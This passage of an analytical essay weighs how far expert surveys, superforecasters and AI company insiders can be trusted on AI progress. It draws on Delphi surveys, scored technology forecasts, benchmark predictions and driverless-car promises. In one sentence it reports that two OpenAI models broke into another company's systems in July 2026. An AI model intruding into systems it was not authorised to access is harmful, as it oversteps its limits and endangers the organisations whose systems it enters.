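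Suppose, for illustration, that 80 out of 100 sceptical verdicts on whole families of methods were right, and that people remember half of the wrong ones but only one in twenty of the right ones. They will remember ten wrong verdicts and four right ones, so a historian who works from famous cases will conclude that such verdicts are right 29% of the time, which is close to the broad score in the table. In general, the odds that a remembered verdict is right are the true odds multiplied by a ratio, the chance that a right verdict is remembered divided by the chance that a wrong one is (here 4 × 0.1 = 0.4). Nobody knows this ratio for real verdicts, so we can't correct the table's score for it.

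Lists of expert errors also tend to get shorter when someone checks them. One widely shared online list names scientists whose colleagues supposedly ridiculed them and later had to admit they were right. A blogger who looked up the first ten entries found that only about a third fitted. Svante Arrhenius's thesis examiners were unimpressed, but Wilhelm Ostwald, one of the leading chemists of the day, travelled to Uppsala to recruit him. Arthur Eddington did attack Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar's work on what became black holes, but Niels Bohr and Wolfgang Pauli quietly took Chandrasekhar's side. Even the list's compiler conceded that nobody had ridiculed Watson and Crick. Hannes Alfvén, whose ideas other physicists ignored for thirty years, does belong on the list.

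The table is also weak evidence about majorities because nobody polled the field on any of the nine sceptical verdicts. Four of them are each essentially one man's opinion (Pierce, Lighthill, Green and Rutherford). Majorities in the 2022 survey of language researchers and in the AAAI survey supported something close to a stall claim, but neither claim has been settled, so measured majorities have no track record yet on this kind of question.

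### Japan's national surveys

Larger samples exist for related questions. Japan has the longest unbroken record, having surveyed experts about every five years since 1971 on what science and technology will achieve over the following thirty years. It uses the Delphi method, in which respondents answer, see a summary of everyone's answers and then answer again, so opinions tend to converge. Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, reports how the first five surveys turned out. Each covered between 644 and 1,149 topics and drew between 1,316 and 2,482 responses. In 2009, twelve panels of experts rated the topics as fully, partly or not realized.

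About 70% of the topics checked from NISTEP's Delphi surveys had been realized at least in part. NISTEP's *The 5th Technology Forecast* gives 64% for an earlier check of 530 topics from the 1971 survey. Many of the topics counted in these totals were only partly realized. IFENG's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) found that 28% of the topics in the first survey were fully realized about twenty years later, but only 10% of those in the fifth. The share not realized at all hardly differed (36% and 32%). Later surveys included more topics about how widely people would use a technology, which are hard to score, and panels often chose "partly".

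All these figures show how many imagined technologies arrived, whatever date the experts had given. Respondents gave something like a sceptical verdict when they predicted that a technology would arrive after the date of the check, in effect "not within about twenty years". Yokoo found that 20% to 30% of these technologies had already arrived, at least in part, so the "not yet" verdicts were right 70% to 80% of the time.

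Accuracy varied widely around that average from field to field. In life science, respondents to the fifth survey had placed 46 topics after 2010, but the panels judged that 29 of them had arrived by the end of 2009. "Not yet" was therefore right for only 37% of these topics. In energy and in space, only one or two topics came early. Yokoo suggests that life science has more room for breakthroughs, and that a survey reporting the median opinion is badly suited to predicting them. For example, in the 1997 survey, just before the announcement of Dolly the sheep, cloned from an adult cell, experts had put the cloning of livestock from such cells at 2015.

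But the panels were generous about what had arrived. Thirteen topics from the fifth survey arrived more than five years early, and all were only "partly realized". One was AI that mimics the brain's thought process. Experts in 1992 had forecast it for 2017, and a panel thought it had been partly achieved by the end of 2009. Few people would have said that about the AI of 2009. A stricter panel would have given the sceptical verdicts a better score than 70% to 80%.

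Some topics specified a method. In the case of solar cells, experts were right about the broader method but too optimistic about the exact one, which is the reverse of the usual error among the sceptics in the table. In 1971 they expected solar-cell materials that convert more than 20% of sunlight by 1984, and that came true. In 1987 they expected large cells made of one particular material, amorphous silicon, to do the same by 1998. The next survey moved the date to 2004, and the panels still judged the topic unrealized in 2009. That year's survey kept the 20% target but no longer named the material.

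### Lists of forecasts that judges scored

The hibernation forecast comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener that listed 100 technical innovations as very likely before the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had a panel judge them. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, eight experts rated each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"), and a forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. About 45% passed. Muehlhauser argues that Kahn and Wiener had expected 90% to 95% to come true, which would make them hugely overconfident, but he also points out that nobody asked other experts about the same 100 items in 1967, so there is no baseline.

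Albright found that about 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with fewer than about half in every other field. A proposed explanation is that steady trends in the cost and power of computers were already visible in 1967. This supports forecasting AI progress by extending trends, at least over periods in which the trends continue. It is weak evidence about predictions that a trend will end, because Kahn and Wiener listed things that would happen.

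*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) found a similar gap. It assessed 81 forecasts for 2020 from five 1990s sources, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists judged whether each technology existed in any country as a fully tested system, a product on sale or something in at least experimental use. Scores ran from 0 (false) to 1 (entirely true) and averaged 0.76. Forecasts about gathering and processing information scored 0.87, and those about weapons, armour and vehicles scored 0.65.

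The 0.76 is probably too high. Kott and Perconti dropped forecasts that were too vague to judge, and they didn't look for technologies that appeared but that no one in the sample had predicted. They also removed the forecasters' caveats, so "possible if research goes well" became "will be available", which could make a forecaster look more or less accurate. Only a handful of the 81 were predictions that something would not happen, for example that laser weapons wouldn't be available on vehicles or aircraft.

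They also summarise an older and much smaller study that did balance forecasts that something would happen with forecasts that it would not. In 1981, researchers drew up 18 scenarios for mental health care, and forecasters expected nine to occur and nine not to. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 forecasts (72%) were right, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about half to nearly nine-tenths.

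Other studies give far lower scores because they require the right date. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine attributes of forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon affected accuracy. It counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast horizon on either side of the predicted date, so a forecast made in 2000 for 2010 succeeded if the event happened between 2007 and 2013. Kott and Perconti report that, by this rule, 38% to 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones.

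Fye and colleagues also found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. People overestimated the wait about as often as they underestimated it. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes a 2012 study for the US Defense Department with much the same findings. The two studies aren't independent, though, because Carie Mullins, who prepared the 2012 study, also worked on the 2013 paper. If the result carries over to AI, it supports using researchers' opinions to judge whether a method can work and measured trends to judge when. The AAAI question was about whether something would happen, which counts in its favour.

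### Forecasts that things will stay the same

A claim that current methods will stall is partly a prediction that some limitation will last. In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) compared predictions of change with predictions that the status quo would continue, all made by Americans over those fifty years. Neither kind was significantly more accurate, even though most proposed technologies fail. Fewer than half of all the predictions had come true or were on the way to doing so.

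Energy costs provide a more recent test. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, checked forecasts for six technologies against actual costs in 2019. Some came from expert elicitations, in which researchers interview or survey specialists and record their estimates as ranges. The others came from simple models fitted to past costs. One is Wright's law,

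cost = a × (total units ever produced)^(−b),

by which cost falls by a fixed percentage every time cumulative production doubles. The other, a version of Moore's law, has cost fall by a fixed percentage every year. The models contain no knowledge of how a solar panel or a battery works.

The models were fairly clearly more accurate than the experts. Their ranges contained the true cost much more often, and CMCC, one of the research centres involved, reports in *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* that the models' central estimates were closer for five of the six technologies. But both methods were too pessimistic, with central forecasts above the actual cost in five of the six cases.

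The researchers warn against generalizing, because the test covered few technologies, the same policies affected many of them, and no forecast looked more than ten years ahead. The energy models forecast cost, which is what people want to know about a solar panel, whereas the scaling law forecasts only prediction error. So the energy study is a reason to trust the scaling law over the experts on whether error will keep falling, but not on whether lower error will be enough.

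### Whether knowing the subject helps

Following a majority of specialists makes sense only if specialists judge better than other informed people. Wise found that expertise in the specific subject made no difference to accuracy, and later studies have had mixed results.

In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of 5, 10 and 25 years. The forecasters gave probabilities that particular countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons or that their borders would change. Each forecast's Brier score was (f − x)², where f is the probability given and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25.

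On nuclear weapons, specialists averaged 0.034 and everyone else 0.057 (lower is better), and the specialists also beat a simple rule that nothing would change. On borders, there was no real difference between specialists (0.097) and others (0.092). Forecasts further ahead were less accurate on both topics, but error grew about two and a half times as fast on borders. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that the study was small, with 13 participants in 1988, four of them specialists, and 34 in 1997.

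Building a bomb takes years and leaves traces that a specialist can learn to read, while borders often change after a sudden crisis. It's hard to say whether the development of AI methods is more like a bomb programme or a border change. Training runs and data centres take time and leave traces, but the invention of a better training method can surprise even people in the field.

Specialists can also be collectively wrong. In *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman (2017) asked 138 cancer researchers whether other laboratories would be able to repeat published experiments on mice. On average, they gave a 75% chance that a repeat would again find a statistically significant effect, but none of the five completed repeats did. Their Brier score, which also covered their forecasts about the size of the effects, was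 0.40, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time.

Those who knew an experiment's topic best did slightly worse than the others, while researchers with more influential publication records did better. Five experiments are too few to establish a failure rate, and critics have questioned how faithfully the laboratories repeated them. Still, this is one of the few cases in which someone measured what a field believed about its methods and saw the outcome soon afterwards. The researchers trusted their own field's results too much. If AI researchers have the same habit, their doubts about their field's main method are more credible than their enthusiasm would be. But many of the AAAI respondents worked in other traditions, so they may not see deep learning as their own method.

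### A defensible range for stall claims

None of these studies scored judgements like the answers to the AAAI question. They scored predictions of whether something would exist by a certain year, when it would arrive or what it would cost, and almost never of whether a particular method would be enough. None compared large majorities with small ones either, so they provide no evidence on how much more a planner should trust a 76% majority than a 55% one.

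The Japanese surveys transfer best because if nothing reaches a goal within twenty years, then no particular method does. So "this method won't get there within twenty years" must be right at least as often as "nothing will get there within twenty years". The 70% to 80% for the second kind of verdict is therefore a minimum for the first, provided that the topics are alike. But AI looks more like life science, where the figure was 37%, than like energy or space, because it moves fast, is well funded and regularly surprises the people who work in it. The Japanese respondents had also said explicitly that these topics were more than about twenty years away, which the AAAI respondents had not said about AGI.

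When most experts say that one well-described method, such as larger pre-training runs with nothing else changed, will stall, it is defensible to expect them to be right 80% to 95% of the time. The table's score for narrow claims is 89%, which is probably too low because of the bias towards famous errors.

A 50% to 80% chance of being right over about twenty years is more reasonable for a claim that covers every method in use in early 2025, including reinforcement learning, step-by-step reasoning and agents. A figure much below 50% would rest on the table's 28%, which comes from cases that are famous largely because the experts were wrong, or on the life-science result, which depends on generous scoring. A figure above 80% would mean trusting this verdict more than the average "not yet" in the Japanese surveys, although nobody has derived a limit that covers all these methods. The lower half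 of the range is supported by experts' underestimates of progress in the energy forecasts and by how quickly AI researchers brought their own dates forward after ChatGPT.

These ranges are judgements informed by the studies, and another reader of the same evidence could reasonably move either end by ten points. They aren't yet likelihood ratios, which depend on how often experts reject methods that would have worked.

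### What a proper dataset would need

A better estimate would have to start from a fixed set of documents instead of famous cases. Someone could collect every verdict on whether a method would be enough from all government reviews of a technology in certain decades, or from all surveys of a scientific society. This would include the unremarkable verdicts that proved right. The Japanese surveys are a good place to start because some of their thousands of topics name a method, and the original reports show how much the experts' answers varied.

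For each verdict, the dataset should record the method, the goal, any date, the share of experts who agreed and any probabilities they gave. The people who define which techniques count as the method should do so before they learn the outcome, because otherwise they could choose a definition that makes the verdict right or wrong. Separate judges should then score each verdict on a narrow and a broad reading, with a strict rule for when it counts as "partly" right.

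If the true reliability is near 65%, estimating it to within ten percentage points either way takes only about 87 verdicts (0.65 × 0.35 × (1.96 / 0.1)² ≈ 87), but they have to be independent.

New surveys could also ask experts about things they judge well. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a promising approach from energy research. Experts are poor at forecasting the cost of a young technology but fairly reliable at rating how complex its design is and how much each unit needs customizing. Researchers therefore collect those ratings and use past technologies with similar ones to estimate how fast the cost will fall. When they tested this on two kinds of solar power and on onshore wind, the projected ranges overlapped 83% to 100% with actual costs. A survey of AI researchers could ask which specific tasks current methods fail at, whether the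 failures shrink as models grow, and what a fix would have to change.

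## Recent forecasts by researchers and company insiders, and the biases of each

Nobody has built such a dataset yet. But since 2021, AI researchers, professional forecasters and company leaders have made many forecasts about AI with specific dates, and a good number of those dates have passed. Checking these forecasts is the most direct test available of whether company insiders understand AI progress better than outsiders.

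### What insiders expect

In July 2026, employees of the companies that build the most capable models published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement with 1,386 signatories, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories wrote that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research", and that progress might then outpace people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing progress across the industry.

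The statement gives no date and doesn't mention AGI. Employees who disagreed had no opposing statement to sign, so the number of signatures doesn't measure the share of staff who hold this view. Some signatories added bolder comments. Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist, wrote that the leading companies are "very close" to AI that can exceed the best people on almost every measure of intelligence.

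*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared the expectations of surveyed Anthropic employees with those of US adults. Ninety-one percent of the employees expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the adults. Over half of the employees expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, while only 5% of US workers expected this of their own work.

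*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (박정환, 2026), a detailed Korean summary, describes the method. In August 2026, 1,334 employees from all departments answered an internal poll, and 10,980 adults answered through an online panel. Between 12% and 21% of the adults, depending on the question, chose "don't know", and the researchers excluded those answers. Employees did not have that option, but they could skip a question. When the polling firm repeated the public survey in September, the 39% had risen to 44%.

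The researchers also fed each person's answers into an economic model to calculate the growth those answers implied for 2030. The median was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for employees. The US economy normally grows 2% to 3% a year and last grew about 17% in a year during the Second World War. No employee was asked to defend the 17.1% figure, which depends on the model as well as the answers.

Company leaders have been more specific. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has for more than a decade put the chance of AGI by 2028 at about 50%. In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House that it expected systems matching Nobel prizewinners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. In October 2025, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI aimed to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028, though this was more a goal than a forecast. The period Anthropic named is now beginning.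 AI has arguably reached Anthropic's standard in mathematics, but that would be hard to argue for most disciplines.

### How recent forecasts turned out

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict scores on two hard tests for language models. On one, a set of competition mathematics problems called MATH, they expected the best model to score about 13% within a year, but it scored 50%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that forecasters underestimated progress again in Steinhardt's next contest, and that experts in the field underestimated it even more.

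A larger contest found the opposite about experts. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, according to Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions whose outcomes were known by mid-2025. Both groups underestimated the pace of AI progress, the superforecasters by more. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of the institute's results, experts had assigned an average probability of 24.6% to the AI outcomes that occurred, and superforecasters 9.7%. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance to one of those outcomes, a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI achieved in July 2025.

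The most recent comparison is *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) by Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Todd scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that when company leaders promised something in six months, a reader who expected it in six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

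The table lists some of the forecasts Todd scored alongside others about the same period. FrontierMath consists of extremely hard mathematics problems, LiveCodeBench Pro consists of competitive programming problems, and Cybench tests hacking skills. METR's measure is again the length of software task that a model completes with 80% reliability.

| Forecast | Forecaster | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
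| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's measure, end of 2026 | Experts | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | Respondents to a survey on 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
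| Cybench, end of 2025 | Respondents to a survey on 2025 | 62% | 82% |

Todd was more optimistic than most forecasters on the first two, but he still greatly underestimated the pace of progress. The experts' 3.4-hour figure comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey. The survey's superforecasters have since become more optimistic than the experts. They expect eight-hour tasks at 80% reliability by 2028, while the experts expect them by 2030.

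The last two rows come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* and weaken the claim that almost everybody expected progress to be slower than it was. The median respondent was nearly exact on FrontierMath, close on tests of computer use and software repair, and badly wrong only on Cybench. Perhaps people who volunteer for such a survey follow AI more closely than a typical panellist. They were also forecasting only a year ahead. One group did very well and another did badly on the same benchmark over partly the same months, so the results depend a lot on who is asked and when.

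Todd has a stake in the result too. In March 2025 he argued publicly that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and critics accused him of believing company hype. He now writes a newsletter on the subject. He also chose which forecasts to score. But he reports his own failures, including two forecasts whose outcomes fell outside his stated range and a $225 billion revenue forecast that may prove much too high.

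The short window matters more than Todd's motives. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last or revert to the old rate. His forecasts were often about halfway between the two rates, and the faster rate continued. Almost every benchmark forecast from those months depended on that one question. A forecaster who got it wrong would underestimate progress on ten benchmarks at once, so ten misses are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

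### Mathematics

The largest error concerned original mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts again surveyed AI researchers, and more than 1,000 who had published at leading conferences answered. Their median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium problem, was about 2054. The Millennium problems are seven problems for which an American institute offered $1 million each in 2000, and mathematicians had solved one by 2024. Todd reports that in September 2026 AI seems to have solved another, on the equations of fluid flow, though formal validation could take several years. By October, AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems.

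A median of 2054 doesn't mean that researchers ruled out 2026. Suppose a researcher thought the chance was the same every year and would add up to 50% after 29 years. The chance within the first 21 months would then be

1 − 2^(−1.75/29) ≈ 0.04.

If the solution holds up, then on this simple reading, something happened that the average respondent had given about a 4% chance. Todd had put the chance of it happening by the end of 2027 at 7%. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few who expected it. Gary Marcus dismissed Schmidt's July 2025 forecast as "pure fantasy".

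This miss deserves more weight than a benchmark score because the problems had no known answers for a model to have seen in training. Todd had expected a large gap between solving hard exercises and producing new ideas, but in mathematics the gap turned out to be small. Mathematics suits current methods unusually well, though, because a computer can check a proof and reward the model for a correct one. A company can't check a new heart disease treatment or management structure by running a program overnight.

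### Company leaders' own record

*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), AI Forecast Ledger's small tracker of public predictions, is less favorable to company leaders than Todd is. It lists five predictions that had come due by September 2026 and counts only one, the Olympiad gold medal, as a hit. Three of the misses came from company heads. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Altman predicted that agents would join the workforce that year.

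Five predictions chosen for the attention they drew can't establish a success rate, and the grading is harsh. Altman had written only that agents "may" join the workforce. Amodei's forecast was wrong for the world as a whole but less wrong at the companies themselves. By June 2026, Anthropic was reporting that Claude wrote the large majority of the code added to the company's own software, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). That was 15 months after the forecast instead of six, which fits Todd's rule, but only at a company that was trying harder than almost any other to make the forecast true.

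*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by a group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, made more checkable predictions. In it, AI takes over programming and then becomes far more able than people during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, so a year of predicted progress took about 18 months. By July 2026 their preliminary figure was 75%. They were grading their own work, but 65% is not a flattering result. The scenario underestimated revenue, giving the largest AI company $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion.

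### Why benchmark misses count only partly

Someone who underestimated how fast AI would improve on FrontierMath could still be right that current methods will stop short of AGI. The AAAI question asked whether current methods would reach AGI, with no date attached, and faster progress than expected so far is only weak evidence that they will.

Benchmarks also measure only a selected part of what people do. Their makers need questions that a computer can mark, and developers can use reinforcement learning to train models on such questions. Makers also tend to choose tasks that current models do badly, which leaves a lot of room for scores to rise quickly. Todd points out that on the relevant scale, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who expects scores to rise by a steady number of percentage points will therefore fail to predict the faster rise in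 the middle of the curve, even if they have no mistaken beliefs about the technology.

On measures less closely tied to benchmarks, forecasters were more accurate or overestimated change. An analysis published by the charitable foundation Open Philanthropy found that participants in a forecasting tournament with cash prizes underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Most forecasters, including Todd, also correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use its models, reports few layoffs, though the companies were hiring less.

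The insiders' boldest expectations are about this last kind of outcome. Growth of 17.1% by 2030 would require AI to change how most of the economy works, and so far the people who expected that change to be slow have been more accurate.

Many sceptics expected current methods to fail at mathematics and programming, and they were wrong by years. If they understood what limits these methods, they should have been able to predict roughly where the methods would fail. Their errors should still lower confidence in their other claims about what the methods can't do. However, the AAAI survey's respondents made no dated forecasts in it, and nobody can score them individually.

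### Driverless cars

Insiders in the driverless-car industry made the opposite mistake, expecting progress too soon. In 2015 Chris Urmson, the head of Google's project, told an audience that his elder son would be old enough to drive in about four and a half years, and that his team was committed to making sure the boy didn't need a licence. Late that year, Musk said Tesla was about two years from complete autonomy. In August 2016 Ford promised to have cars with no steering wheel in a ride service by 2021. A month later John Zimmer, Lyft's president, predicted that driverless cars would provide most of the company's rides within five years.

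In October 2020 Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix. That was close to Urmson's date, but the service covered only a few suburbs with wide roads and little rain. Lyft sold its driverless-car division in 2021, when people still drove nearly all its rides. Ford's partner, Argo AI, closed in 2022. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi company, Cruise, in 2024, after a Cruise car had dragged a pedestrian. Tesla began a small service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car. By late 2026 Waymo was giving hundreds of thousands of driverless rides a week, but people still drove almost every car in the country.

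These forecasters could see test results that outsiders couldn't, and their engineers had already built cars that drove well most of the time, but that wasn't reliable enough. Americans drive about 80 million miles for each death on the roads. A car that makes a serious mistake once in 10,000 miles would look superb in a demonstration but would still make more than one a year for an average driver. The remaining mistakes come from rare situations, each of which engineers may need to find and handle.

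In 2016 Steven Shladover, a transport researcher at Berkeley, wrote that cars able to drive themselves in every situation would not arrive until about 2075. Several companies had promised something close to that by 2021. No such car exists ten years on, so his forecast has been more accurate than theirs so far, though 2075 may prove far too late.

How far this carries over to language models depends on the consequences of failure. A programming agent can run its code, see it crash and try again, whereas a car that crashes at a junction can't. Developers have therefore been able to sell agents long before they are reliable. But demanding definitions of AGI, such as METR's, include projects that last months, where reliability matters in much the same way. The self-driving case also shows that Todd's rule of thumb can't be relied on much. Six months became six to 18 for language models, a factor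 of up to three, but the factor for Musk's two years is already more than five.

As with the famous errors of sceptics, people remember these forecasts partly because they failed, so their record does not apply directly to AI companies. The forecasts do show that people can have private test results, billions of dollars and a sincere belief in their predictions, and still be wrong by a decade about when a technology will be widely used.

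### What insiders know and what they stand to gain

Employees of AI companies see models months before anyone else does, including some that are never released. Nolan reports that one of the two OpenAI models that broke into another company's systems in July 2026 was an unreleased research system more capable than any model on sale. Insiders also know about failed experiments, which companies seldom publish.

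Company insiders see AI at work on a scale rare elsewhere. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026, interactive AI agents there worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. The same employees produced more as they adopted new tools. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Someone who works this way every day may understand the technology better than a professor who occasionally tries a chatbot, or may wrongly assume that a hospital or a building firm will soon work the same way.

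Private information of this kind goes out of date quickly. Knowing what an unreleased model can do helps predict what the public will see next spring, but it helps much less with predicting 2030, which depends on models that nobody has trained yet. This fits the record so far, in which company leaders have forecast fairly well over periods of months. It also fits the Anthropic survey, in which employees and the public largely agreed on what AI could already do and disagreed mostly about what it would do later.

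Even people with full access are surprised. Matthew Rahtz, a Google engineer who had spent three years evaluating what AI models can do, wrote beneath the July statement that the recent pace "has been a shock". Stephanie Chan, a Google researcher, wrote of being surprised every few months despite constantly revising predictions. So many insiders would probably not admit they had been too cautious if their forecasts came mainly from a wish to sell the product.

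But the financial stakes are large. Many employees hold shares whose value depends on investors believing that AI will keep improving quickly. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a company that built itself around the fear that AI could end humanity and is now publicly traded and worth $1 trillion. Leaders also have to raise money for the next round of data centres, and investors are unlikely to fund them if the company expects its technology to stall.

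Selection may matter as much as money. People who think language models are a dead end rarely apply to work on them, and some who come to think so leave. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded a company to develop his alternative. A company's staff would therefore be more optimistic than outsiders even if nobody lied and nobody learned anything from working there. In the Anthropic survey, 91% of employees and 39% of the public expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, which gives odds of about 10 and 0.64. For selection alone to explain the difference, people who held that expectation would have to be about 16 times as likely as others to end up on the staff. That would be strong selection, but Anthropic hires mainly from a group that was probably already more optimistic than the public, so much weaker selection from that group could explain a good part of the difference.

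Former insiders offer a partial check, because they keep their knowledge but no longer have the same incentives. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected this to cost him his shares. He still expects faster progress than most people who stayed. In a November 2026 discussion, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he put the chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at over 50%. Ege Erdil, who co-founded an AI start-up and so has more to gain from optimism, put it at about 20%, with 2040 as his median date for full automation. Shares clearly don't explain the gap between their forecasts. But Kokotajlo is now known for predicting fast progress, so his reputation is at stake, and he may have joined OpenAI because he already expected fast progress.

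Academics lack most of these financial interests, though some consult for the companies or hope to work there. But a university group can't train a leading model, rarely sees an unreleased one, and has to guess at methods from what companies choose to publish. Its researchers can easily mistake the limits of last year's public model for the limits of the method used to build it.

Even if they have no financial interest, they also have work of their own to defend. Someone who has spent 20 years on symbolic reasoning has a reputation, students and grant applications that depend on deep learning not being enough. Judging by the AAAI answers on reasoning, many of the society's members favour such methods. It would be unfair to dismiss them for this, since people often join a rival tradition because they have noticed a real weakness in the dominant one.

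### The certainty trough

In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a study of nuclear missile guidance, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie drew a rough graph of people's uncertainty about a technology against their distance from those who produce knowledge about it. The engineers who built and tested the guidance systems were fairly uncertain, because they knew how the accuracy figures were produced and what could be wrong with them. People committed to the missile programme who didn't do that work, such as officials and managers, were the most confident, and their place on the graph is called the certainty trough. Uncertainty was highest among outsiders who distrusted the programme or supported a rival, such as the crewed bomber.

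In AI, researchers who train models would be at the near end of the graph. Executives, sales staff and investors would be in the trough, and academics with rival methods would be at the far end. If the pattern holds, planners should trust a confident chief executive less than a hesitant engineer from the same company. They should also expect distant critics to doubt the technology whether or not it works, just as bomber enthusiasts would have doubted an accurate missile.

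It's unclear whether the pattern holds. MacKenzie sketched his curve from interviews and documents, without measured values. When the anthropologist Myanna Lahsen studied climate modellers in the 1990s and early 2000s, she found that they were sometimes too confident in their models, partly because they also promoted the models in public. Many AI researchers resemble those modellers. They build AI models, use them all day, own shares in the companies that make them and explain them to the public, so they belong at two places on MacKenzie's curve.

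The comments by Rahtz and Chan seem to show the uncertainty that MacKenzie would predict among people close to the research, and the July statement also says it is "hard to predict" how much automated research would speed up progress. A better test would compare what Anthropic's model trainers and its sales staff expect for 2030. If the trainers were less sure, or gave wider ranges, planners could put more weight on their answers than on a company-wide figure.

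### Calls to slow one's own industry

Courts and historians tend to believe testimony that harms the person who gives it. The same principle seems to apply when 1,386 people ask for tools that could slow the work they are paid for. Company heads went further that September, when Amodei published an essay calling for a deliberate slowdown and leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within a day, according to Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*.

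The usual reply is that such warnings are good publicity, because a company that calls its product dangerously powerful is also calling it powerful, which may appeal to investors. The signatories also gave up little by making the July request. Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy and had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause but not a pause itself. Limits that apply to every company could also benefit those already in front by making it harder for others to catch up.

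What happened after the September calls is some evidence against the publicity theory. AI stocks fell in the following days, and Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's plans to go public. If the aim was to excite investors, it failed at first. Martin offers a less cynical explanation for the gap between words and conduct, a prisoner's dilemma in which each company would prefer a general slowdown but loses if it slows down alone, so leaders can keep racing even if they mean what they say.

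The warnings are therefore moderately good evidence that many insiders sincerely expect rapid progress. They are much weaker evidence that the expectation is correct, because sincere forecasts can be wrong, as Urmson's presumably sincere one about his son's driving licence was. Greater sacrifices, such as holding back a profitable model when a competitor hasn't, would show more about how firmly the companies believe it. Anthropic went ahead with its stock-market listing about two months after Amodei's essay.

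## Combining the surveys with insider forecasts

Researchers have recently underestimated AI's progress, and company leaders have often promised too much too soon. A planner therefore has reason to use both groups' forecasts without accepting either as it stands. The planner can combine them quickly with an opinion pool, a formula that merges several people's probabilities into one, but deciding what to put into the formula takes much longer.

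### Putting both groups on the same question

The AAAI respondents judged whether a method would reach an undefined goal, with no deadline. Company insiders usually predict that something will happen by a certain year. A planner can't average these answers, so he or she first has to choose one question and estimate how each group would answer it.

Suppose researchers see a 15% chance, and insiders a 60% chance, that by the end of 2035 some AI system, released or not, will be able to do nearly all non-physical professional work at an expert level. These figures are illustrative but not far-fetched.

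The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a chance of roughly 20% by 2039, 13 years away. If the chance is the same every year, the figure for nine years is

1 − 0.8^(9/13) ≈ 0.14.
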